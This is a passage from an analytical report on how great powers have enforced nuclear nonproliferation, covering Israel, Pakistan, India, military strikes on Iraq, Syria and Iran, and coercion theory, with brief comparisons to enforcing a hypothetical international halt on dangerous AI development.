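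Evidence from American allies is mixed. In April 2023 the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. Anderson and his co-authors see this as Washington having to offer more for the same restraint. In November 2025 the United States went further and agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. Fifty years earlier, it had threatened the whole alliance with South Korea to prevent reprocessing. Yet South Korea remains in the NPT without nuclear weapons, and no close American ally has openly started a weapons programme.

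Sanctions on Iran show a clearer loss of unity among the great powers. When Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them. A country that can sell its oil to China has less to fear from Western sanctions, and the deterrent effect Miller found depends on that fear.

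## Israel, Pakistan and India outside the nuclear treaty

South Korea and Taiwan yielded to American pressure because they depended on the United States. Israel and Pakistan also relied on American aircraft or aid, but they built nuclear weapons anyway. India, which depended much less on the United States, built them too.

### Israel: visits to Dimona

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a nuclear complex at Dimona. American officials discovered the complex in 1960. President Kennedy wanted American scientists to visit twice a year, because Israel could otherwise remove fuel every six months and extract plutonium for weapons. In July 1963 he warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona, according to letters published by the National Security Archive (2019). The Archive's *The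 Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls the demands unprecedented, because the United States had not helped to build Dimona and Israel had violated no law or agreement.

Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply. He accepted regular visits in principle but did not commit to two a year. American teams had toured the site in 1961 and 1962, and they visited once a year from 1964 to 1969.

The American visits to Dimona failed because Israel deceived the visitors. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes a six-storey underground plant for extracting plutonium, which the Americans never saw. Staff spent weeks before each visit disguising the site. In April 1967 the American team reported that Dimona had no such plant, finished or under construction, although Israeli sources had told American diplomats otherwise. About a month later, on the eve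 of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

### The understanding of 1969

The United States also had leverage because Israel wanted to buy F-4 Phantom jets. In late 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried and failed to link the sale to Israel's signing the NPT. Israel would only repeat its pledge not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. According to Burr and Cohen (2014), the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, took "introduce" to mean testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging one, while Warnke took it to mean having all the physical parts of one. President Johnson told Warnke not to press the point, and each government kept its own interpretation.

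The argument resumed under President Nixon. The Pentagon's leaders wanted to use delivery of the Phantom jets Israel had bought as leverage to make it sign the treaty and stop its weapons work. The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Nixon refused to put these conditions on the delivery, so his diplomats had nothing to threaten Israel with.

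Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of what they agreed has surfaced. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon and that Nixon stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona.

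By 1969 it was probably too late to make Israel disarm. Kennedy had made his threat at a better time, but it gained only access to the site, and Israel controlled what the visitors saw. Nixon also cared little about the treaty, and in February 1969 he ordered officials not to plan any pressure on other countries to join it.

### Pakistan: a cut-off with exemptions

Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant but backed out under American pressure in 1978. By then Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, using parts bought from private firms and designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

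Two American sanctions laws of the 1970s applied to Pakistan (Hathaway 2000, *Confrontation and Retreat*). The Symington amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology outside safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 barred aid to any country, other than the five recognised nuclear powers, that exploded a nuclear device. President Carter invoked the Symington amendment against Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment plant.

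That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted by Brands in Maddux and Macdonald). In December 1981 Congress let the president exempt Pakistan from the Symington amendment in the national interest (recounted in former senator Larry Pressler's memoir). Waivers kept aid flowing from 1982 to 1990.

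President Reagan relied on private warnings instead. According to *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015), he told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, in 1982 that aid would stop if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling or testing a bomb. In 1984 American officials wanted to add a limit on enrichment. Zia had told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent, which is enough for power reactors but not for bombs, and the officials wanted that promise in writing.

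Officials then argued over how clearly to state the penalty. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to cut aid. He thought anything vaguer would lead Zia to expect the aid to continue. Reagan's letter said only that going above 5 per cent would have "the same significance" as the other forbidden steps. Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb and did not mention the limit.

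By July 1987 Pakistan had crossed it, according to a summary of Adelman's memos in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. That month American agents arrested a Pakistani national, Arshed Pervez, for trying to buy nuclear goods illegally. Another law, the Solarz amendment, penalised such smuggling by cutting aid. Reagan invoked it but immediately waived the penalty, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports.

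The Pressler amendment of 1985 required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would make it less likely to acquire one. The legal limit was now possession, a much later stage than the enrichment that had triggered the 1979 cut-off. Presidents made the certification until 1989, by which time officials believed that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush could not make it, and most aid stopped. Washington also withheld F-16 fighters for which Pakistan had paid hundreds of millions of dollars.

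Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so Washington had much less to lose from the cut-off. The cut-off had also lost most of its use, because Pakistan had already acquired the means to make a bomb. In Miller's terms, Pakistan stood to lose a great deal from sanctions in the 1980s but had good reason to think them unlikely. Congress exempted most economic aid from the law in 1995. Pressler had argued in the Senate that weakening the law for any reason would harm more important nuclear goals (Congressional Record (1995)).

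### China undoes the embargo

While Western governments tried to stop sales to Pakistan, China gave it some of the hardest things to make. Khan later wrote that in 1982 China supplied a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. China has denied helping Pakistan build weapons, and Khan had reasons to spread the blame for his own dealings. But the State Department concluded by 1983 that China was assisting the programme, and in 2004 investigators in Libya found a Chinese bomb design among papers that Khan's network had sold.

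China was still outside the NPT and free to help Pakistan build nuclear weapons. It had fought India in 1962, and a nuclear-armed Pakistan would tie down India, which was friendly with Moscow. The United States objected privately but wanted both countries' help against the Soviet Union.

Even after China joined the treaty, one of its state companies sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for enrichment centrifuges in the mid-1990s. The United States accepted China's assurance that its leaders had not known of the sale and imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were not under international safeguards. A supplier like China is a serious weakness in the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the two leading powers can restrain each other's exports and still fail to stop the spread of nuclear weapons if a third country has the technology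 and a reason to share it.

### India's tests and Resolution 1172

After India's 1974 test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation. The United States demanded full-scope safeguards under its 1978 law, and India refused. The United States eventually stopped supplying fuel to the American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, but France took over in 1982, followed later by China and Russia. The wider embargo still slowed India's nuclear power programme and left it short of uranium.

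India did not test again for 24 years. In 1995 the United States saw test preparations in satellite images, its ambassador confronted the Indian government, and India called off the test. In 1998 Indian engineers hid their work better, and India exploded five devices on 11 and 13 May. Pakistan announced six tests on 28 and 30 May.

On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1172, with both the United States and China in favour. It condemned the tests and demanded that India and Pakistan conduct no more. It also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them, and urged them to join the NPT and the new treaty banning all nuclear tests. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII and imposed no sanctions. Both countries stopped testing, as each had already said it would, but continued to develop weapons and produce material for them. The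 great powers agreed on what India and Pakistan should do, but were unwilling to sacrifice much to make them do it.

The United States imposed its own sanctions after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The tests triggered the Glenn amendment for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. The law required the president to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, to stop American banks from lending to the two governments, and to oppose loans from international lenders. Congress had to change the law before the president could lift the penalties.

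In July 1998 Congress exempted agricultural credits from the sanctions on India and Pakistan, so that American farmers could take part in a Pakistani tender for 365,000 tons of wheat that closed the next day. The same month the Clinton administration said it would not oppose talks on a new International Monetary Fund loan to Pakistan. President Clinton lifted some restrictions in December, and in October 1999 Congress let him waive the rest indefinitely. President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

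In 1999, Hathaway reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fresh start or shameful retreat on South Asia?* that few experts thought the sanctions could make India or Pakistan disarm, but many feared that dropping them would encourage Iran, Iraq and North Korea. If Miller is right about deterrence, those experts had reason to worry, because a law that punishes nuclear tests deters much less once other countries have seen how quickly farmers, exporters and a new war can weaken it.

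### The exemption for India

In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear sites and to put 14 of its 22 reactors under permanent safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 test, still required full-scope safeguards, and changing its rules took the consent of all 45 members. Some members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted and wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again. On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and a new Indian statement that it would keep its voluntary halt to testing, the group exempted India without that condition.

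Supporters argued that three decades of denying India nuclear trade had not disarmed it and never would. They said the deal would at least open more reactors to inspectors, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, backed it. India also needed electricity, and the Bush administration wanted a strong partner in Asia as China's power grew.

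Opponents replied that India would get the nuclear trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. It did not have to stop making bomb material or sign the test ban treaty. Eight reactors stayed outside safeguards, and imported fuel for its civilian reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. Critics also expected other suppliers to demand exceptions for their own partners.

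China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan. It did not ask for an exemption, and said the sale was covered by an agreement it made before joining the suppliers' group in 2004. The United States disagreed, but its own deal with India made the objection less persuasive. Other predictions of harm have proved less accurate. India has not tested a nuclear weapon again, and no country has left the NPT over India's exemption. American companies gained little, since none began building a reactor in India in the following fifteen years.

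In Verdier's model, the great powers would leave a state like India outside the treaty and keep punishing it. They did continue to exclude India, but they dropped much of the punishment.

### Settling for less

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, argue that the United States first tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, even though they were friendly states. When that failed, it made deals with them to prevent nuclear tests, public declarations, the final assembly of weapons, or the transfer of nuclear material to others.

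Israel has kept its side of the bargain for more than half a century. It has not declared that it has nuclear weapons, and no Israeli test has been confirmed. Pakistan did not test until India did. American policy failed badly at preventing transfers of nuclear technology from Pakistan. From the late 1980s, A. Q. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Even the successes are hard to credit entirely to American pressure, because Israel and South Africa had their own reasons for wanting secrecy. Macdonald, reviewing the article, suspects that the United States would have pushed harder, for instance by tying the Phantoms to the NPT, if these countries had been less useful to it. The fallback goals were worth pursuing because they reduced the damage from a failed policy, but they do not show that Washington could enforce the treaty's central limit on a state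 that had refused it.

Silence could also protect the treaty. Exposing a secret programme helps if pressure can stop it, because other countries see the rule enforced. If pressure cannot stop it, exposure may frighten neighbours into starting their own programmes and lead others to conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought. In July 1969 Kissinger wrote of Israel's bomb that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". By 1975 American intelligence was convinced that Israel had nuclear weapons, but the State Department would not tell Congress that it was certain, partly because it feared the reaction in the Middle East and among allies.

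American governments behaved in roughly this way elsewhere. At times they also concealed what they knew about the nuclear programmes of Pakistan, India, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, which they thought would be hard to stop and likely to prompt other states to follow. They leaked South Korea's programme to the press, expecting South Korea to give in. They also exposed Brazil's programme, which they did not expect to stop but thought unlikely to prompt others. The pattern has exceptions, such as Carter's public confrontation with South Africa in 1977. The United States also had a simpler motive for silence about Pakistan, because admitting what Pakistan was doing would have triggered sanctions that Washington did not want to impose.

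Once other states know that an enforcer hides some violations, they have less reason to believe it when it reports none. Hiding violations also looks unfair. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) observed that many developing countries resisted punishing Iran while Israel got "a pass".

These compromises made sense because an untested, undeclared bomb does much less harm than an open arms race. The same reasoning would fail for an AI system that, as the MIRI group fears, could endanger everyone no matter where it was built. Secrecy would not make such a system safer, and an enforcer that hid it would deprive other countries of time to respond. A ban on transfers could still stop copies from spreading, but it would not remove the original danger.

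A fallback limit could help only if it stopped development well short of the dangerous point. The 5 per cent enrichment limit for Pakistan was of this kind, but it failed because inspectors had no access to Kahuta and Reagan would not cut off aid when Pakistan crossed it. If the risk from AI instead grows gradually with each additional or more capable system, slowing a state outside the agreement or limiting what it shares would still help after a halt had failed.

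## Military force against nuclear programmes

The United States has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, and Israel has bombed sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. All three target countries had joined the NPT by 1970 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. Israel has never joined, and the United States never bombed Israel, Pakistan or India to stop them from building nuclear weapons.

### Why the targets were members

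No great power is known to have attacked the nuclear programme of a state that had never joined the NPT. American and Soviet officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the 1960s, and India considered striking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s. Iraq, which was an NPT member but not a great power, fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in February 1991.

Politics explains this pattern better than law does. The NPT gives no state authority to attack a member that cheats, as JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* points out, and the UN Charter's limits on force protect members and non-members alike. Among the non-members, Israel and Pakistan were American partners, India had a friendship treaty with Moscow, and Washington wanted South Africa's help in the region. The members suspected of cheating were hostile to the United States or Israel,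 and none had yet finished a bomb.

Membership also made an attack easier to plan and to justify publicly, because inspectors knew where the declared plants were and could report violations. An enforcer would have neither advantage against most countries outside a US–China AI halt, so the cases below are only indirect evidence of what force could achieve against those countries.

### Single raids: Osirak and Syria

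In the 1970s France sold Iraq a research reactor called Osirak, which was built near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, Israeli F-16s destroyed it. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors, but imposed no penalty.

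The raid permanently removed Iraq's Osirak reactor, since France never replaced it. Whether it slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and that the reactor was poorly suited to supplying one, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had detained, and put him in charge of a secret effort to enrich uranium. That route was slower and harder, but Braut-Hegghammer finds it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later.

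Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb. Recordings that American forces captured in 2003 support this claim. In the late 1970s he was telling his officials that nuclear weapons would allow Iraq to fight a long conventional war against Israel. Even without the raid, a leader with that aim might have started an enrichment programme, and he would then have had a reactor as well. The raid probably delayed the plutonium route and made Saddam put more effort into enrichment. It also moved the work out of inspectors' sight, and foreign governments badly underestimated that work for the rest of the decade.

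Israel's second raid, in September 2007, had fewer side effects than its first. Its aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria that American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb it and had suggested diplomacy. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria cleared the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor.

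In 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council over Russian and Chinese opposition, but the Council did nothing. The case stayed open until after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The new authorities cooperated, and the UK government's *Syria* (2026) says the agency's work has established that Assad's government built an undeclared reactor at the site. In September 2026 Britain supported taking the case off the board's regular agenda.

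Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. The raid worked under unusually good conditions, because the programme depended on one building and one foreign supplier. Civil war broke out less than four years later, and the government lost control of the area.

### When states attack

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled data on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies differed widely, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. This helps to explain why Washington considered bombing China but not Israel. In a 2011 article, they found that attacks had delayed some programmes but that there were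 few clear successes.

How long an attack delays a nuclear programme is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the programme would have moved without the attack. Even immediate estimates differ widely. In July 2025 the Pentagon said American strikes had set Iran back one to two years, although an early assessment by its intelligence agency had put the delay at only months.

Attackers also have to decide when to strike. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that has imperfect information about a rival's nuclear programme. If the two cannot reach a deal, the state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Much of the result depends on luck, because the rival may finish a bomb before the state notices, or the state may start a war over a programme that is less advanced than it believed.

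The model also implies that slowing a programme or monitoring it better can encourage a state to try for a bomb. One explanation is that an enemy confident of detecting the final step towards a bomb has less reason to attack early, so starting a programme becomes safer. Bas and Coe find that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the dealings between such pairs of states.

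### Disarming Iraq

Iraq's enrichment programme survived until the Gulf War of 1991. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel that it had promised to use only for research. The American-led bombing interrupted this work and damaged several plants, but inspectors later found many more nuclear sites than its planners had known about.

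Most of Iraq's disarmament came after the fighting. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, passed Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and hand over all material usable in a nuclear weapon. Until it did, other countries could not buy its oil. A new UN commission and the IAEA had the right to go anywhere in Iraq.

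Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September Iraqi forces held another team in a car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the weapons programme. But the inspectors kept returning, and by early 1994 they had removed all the weapons-usable nuclear material that they knew of. They had advantages that enforcers rarely have. Iraq had just lost a war, it could not sell its oil freely, and all five permanent members of the Security Council had accepted the terms.

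Ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly under the embargo, and the unity behind it did not last, as France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to ease the sanctions. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In 1998 Congress made the removal of Saddam's government official policy. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors that year, and they left shortly before American and British air strikes in December.

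Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the threat of an American invasion. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and Britain failed to win the Council's approval for war and invaded without it on 20 March. The American team that searched Iraq afterwards concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons.

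Saddam had contributed to the enforcing governments' error by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. He also told American interrogators that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure of what Iraq had. Still, the inspectors were right, and Iraq is the clearest example of the mistaken war that Bas and Coe describe.

### Why strong threats can fail

After 1997, Iraq had little reason to believe that complying would spare it. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) attributes the poor record of American threats mainly to this assurance dilemma. Estimates of their success rate range from 18 to 31 per cent.

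Steps that make a threat more believable can also make it harder for a country to believe that it will be safe if it complies. Suppose punishment would do a country 20 units of harm, and the country puts the chance of punishment at 0.5 if it defies the demand and 0.1 if it complies. Complying then spares it an expected (0.5 − 0.1) × 20 = 8 units of harm. Now suppose the enforcer moves an invasion force to the border, and the country raises its first estimate to 0.8. But it also raises the second to 0.5, because the troops look like preparations for an attack that will come whatever it does. Complying now spares it only (0.8 − 0.5) × 20 = 6 units, so it has less reason to comply than before.

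Pauly gives three reasons why a target may fear punishment after complying. The enforcer may have other demands and keep up the pressure until the target meets them. Another enforcer may punish the target anyway. A confession may also reveal previously unknown wrongdoing that invites further threats. Enforcers can reduce these fears by tying each punishment to one demand, by showing that they control any partner who might spoil the deal, and by telling the target what wrongdoing they already know about.

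States that make threats rarely put much effort into assuring their targets that they won't be punished if they comply. Pauly counted such threats and assurances in published US national security strategies since 1987 and found about thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He also argues that the United States has trouble coercing weak countries partly because it is so strong, since they can easily see that it could punish them but not that it would hold back if they complied.

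### Libya's bargain

Libya, an NPT member since 1975, had been buying enrichment equipment from A. Q. Khan's network. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence and offered to discuss their weapons. In October American and British officials arranged for the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, to divert to an Italian port, where the officials removed the cargo. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks American aircraft were flying out the most sensitive equipment.

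American officials credited the invasion of Iraq and the seizure of the ship for Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Both probably mattered, but Libya had been trying to end its isolation since the 1990s, and the secret talks began months before the seizure. Pauly's remedies fit what happened. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and agreed to pay compensation. Libya could therefore see that meeting a demand would end the punishment tied to it, even while the weapons question was still open. From the seizure, Libya then learned that its suppliers' secrets were already known, so it had less to lose by confessing.

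In March 2011, during an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, the United States, Britain and France led an air campaign that the Security Council had authorised to protect civilians. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The war had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and Libya had assembled so few centrifuges by 2003 that it might not have had a bomb by 2011 even if it had kept its programme. But within days of the first air strikes, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and North Korea's foreign ministry both presented Libya as a warning against giving up a nuclear programme. Khamenei said that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West.

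Khamenei's government nevertheless signed a nuclear agreement four years later. The Libyan example raised the price of a deal without making one impossible.

### Iran, from sanctions to an agreement

In 2006 the IAEA's board referred Iran's case to the Security Council because Iran had not helped inspectors investigate undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2010. Russia and China voted for all of them but weakened some of the terms. Later American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks did much more economic damage.

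Iran had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 in 2013. Sabotage slowed this expansion only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would use only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment for at least ten years. It would also enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, for fifteen years. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return the six powers lifted most nuclear sanctions. The agreement did not cover disputes over missiles and Iran's support for armed groups, which is consistent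 with Pauly's advice to separate demands.

The agreement also prevented Russia and China from using their Security Council vetoes to block the return of UN sanctions. If any of the other parties complained that Iran was cheating, the Council had thirty days to vote on keeping the sanctions relief. Without such a vote, the old sanctions came back, so a permanent member that wanted them could restore them by vetoing the relief.

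Iran was complying when the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the agreement's limits one after another, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that in February 2021 Iran stopped observing the stronger inspection rules and the duty to give early notice of new plants. The agency has been unable to check Iran's centrifuge workshops since then.

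### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began its attack on Iran that morning. Iran and the United States had scheduled another round of nuclear talks for 15 June. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites, and a ceasefire took hold two days later.

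*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes also ended inspections there. The IAEA withdrew its staff for safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed a new resolution against it.

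By then UN sanctions had returned. Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day procedure for restoring them in August 2025. In September Russia and China sought a six-month extension of the sanctions relief, but only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it, and the old resolutions came back into force at the end of the month. The designers of the 2015 agreement had made the procedure veto-proof, so Russia and China could not block it, but both countries called it legally void and refused to apply the sanctions.

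### The war of 2026

American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the head of the IAEA present to advise on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. It was the second time in nine months that Iran had been attacked during negotiations. A government in that position has good reason to doubt that further concessions will keep it safe.

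The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) says the war killed thousands of people and did not fundamentally change the state of Iran's nuclear programme. The association opposed the war, but it credits the 2025 strikes with setting the programme back and halting near-weapons-grade enrichment. It did not consider the programme an imminent threat in June 2026.

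Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil, raised prices around the world. On 17 May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed backup diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026). America's allies France, Germany and Britain stated in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026) that they had taken no part in the strikes.

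A June memorandum stopped the main fighting and gave the two sides 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, but they did not reach one. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran hit American targets in Jordan (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). In October both governments threatened to escalate while insisting that they still wanted a deal. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) notes that the reported American plans include a very large bomb that explodes in the air, which would probably do little damage to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried nuclear site that President Trump had threatened to strike.

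The war also reduced support for the American government at home. Vice President JD Vance blamed it for the Republican losses in the November elections. Trump said that month he would bomb Iran again, but also that the United States did not need a deal. He moved Vance from the negotiations to domestic issues. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) finds it unclear how Trump plans to deal with what remains of the nuclear programme.

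### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the first strikes began in June 2025. Its head, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and chose to build them. Inspectors had verified nearly all of it but have not seen it since the strikes began, and the agency says it cannot report the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

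Part of Iran's highly enriched uranium may be in tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran stored such material before the strikes. Satellite images have shown vehicles moving regularly around the entrance. The enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 may be in the same tunnels, but the IAEA said in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it knew neither the plant's exact location nor whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). In the quarter before that report, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

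Western governments blame Iran for this, pointing out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites and that the safeguards agreement does not allow suspension. Iran says the attacks and the threat of more make normal inspections impossible. In November its ambassador to the agency argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran is legally bound to admit the inspectors, but it has an obvious reason not to reveal where the uranium is while the United States is threatening to bomb again.

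The strikes put Iran's known enrichment plants out of operation but also left inspectors unable to account for the most dangerous material. If the Pentagon was right that the first strikes delayed the programme by one to two years, most of that delay had passed by the end of 2026.

### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

The IAEA's board could have reported Iran to the Security Council in June 2025 but repeatedly delayed to give Iran more time, as the sponsors explained in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. The same step twenty years earlier had led to sanctions that Russia and China supported. This time both joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council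 as unlikely.

The dispute had already contributed to the failure of the NPT Review Conference, which members normally hold every five years. The conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure.

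Other disputes contributed to the conference's failure. Russia apparently objected to a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and had it removed, and the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to weaken the commitments on disarmament. The American delegate suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance, while the Chinese delegate still called the treaty a cornerstone (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)). The failure did not change anyone's legal duties, since the treaty remains in force even without an agreed document.

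Iran was still a member in late November 2026. In September a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, had proposed an urgent bill to leave, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, replied that Iran would remain a member on the instructions of higher officials, the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) reported. On 23 November the committee's chairman said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided on it, according to the Russian parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026).

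Ardestani also thought that Iran should leave the NPT only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing a withdrawal earlier would bring it further harm. Article X of the treaty requires three months' notice, meant to give other states time to respond, but a government that followed his advice would give notice only after it had built a weapon.

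## Chemical weapons and the forced accession of Syria

In 2013 the United States and Russia worked together to make Syria give up its chemical weapons, whereas Russia and China opposed the American strikes on Iran. An American threat to bomb Syria helped bring it into the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which it had stayed out of for twenty years. The convention grew partly out of a deal between Washington and Moscow.

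### From banning use to banning the weapons

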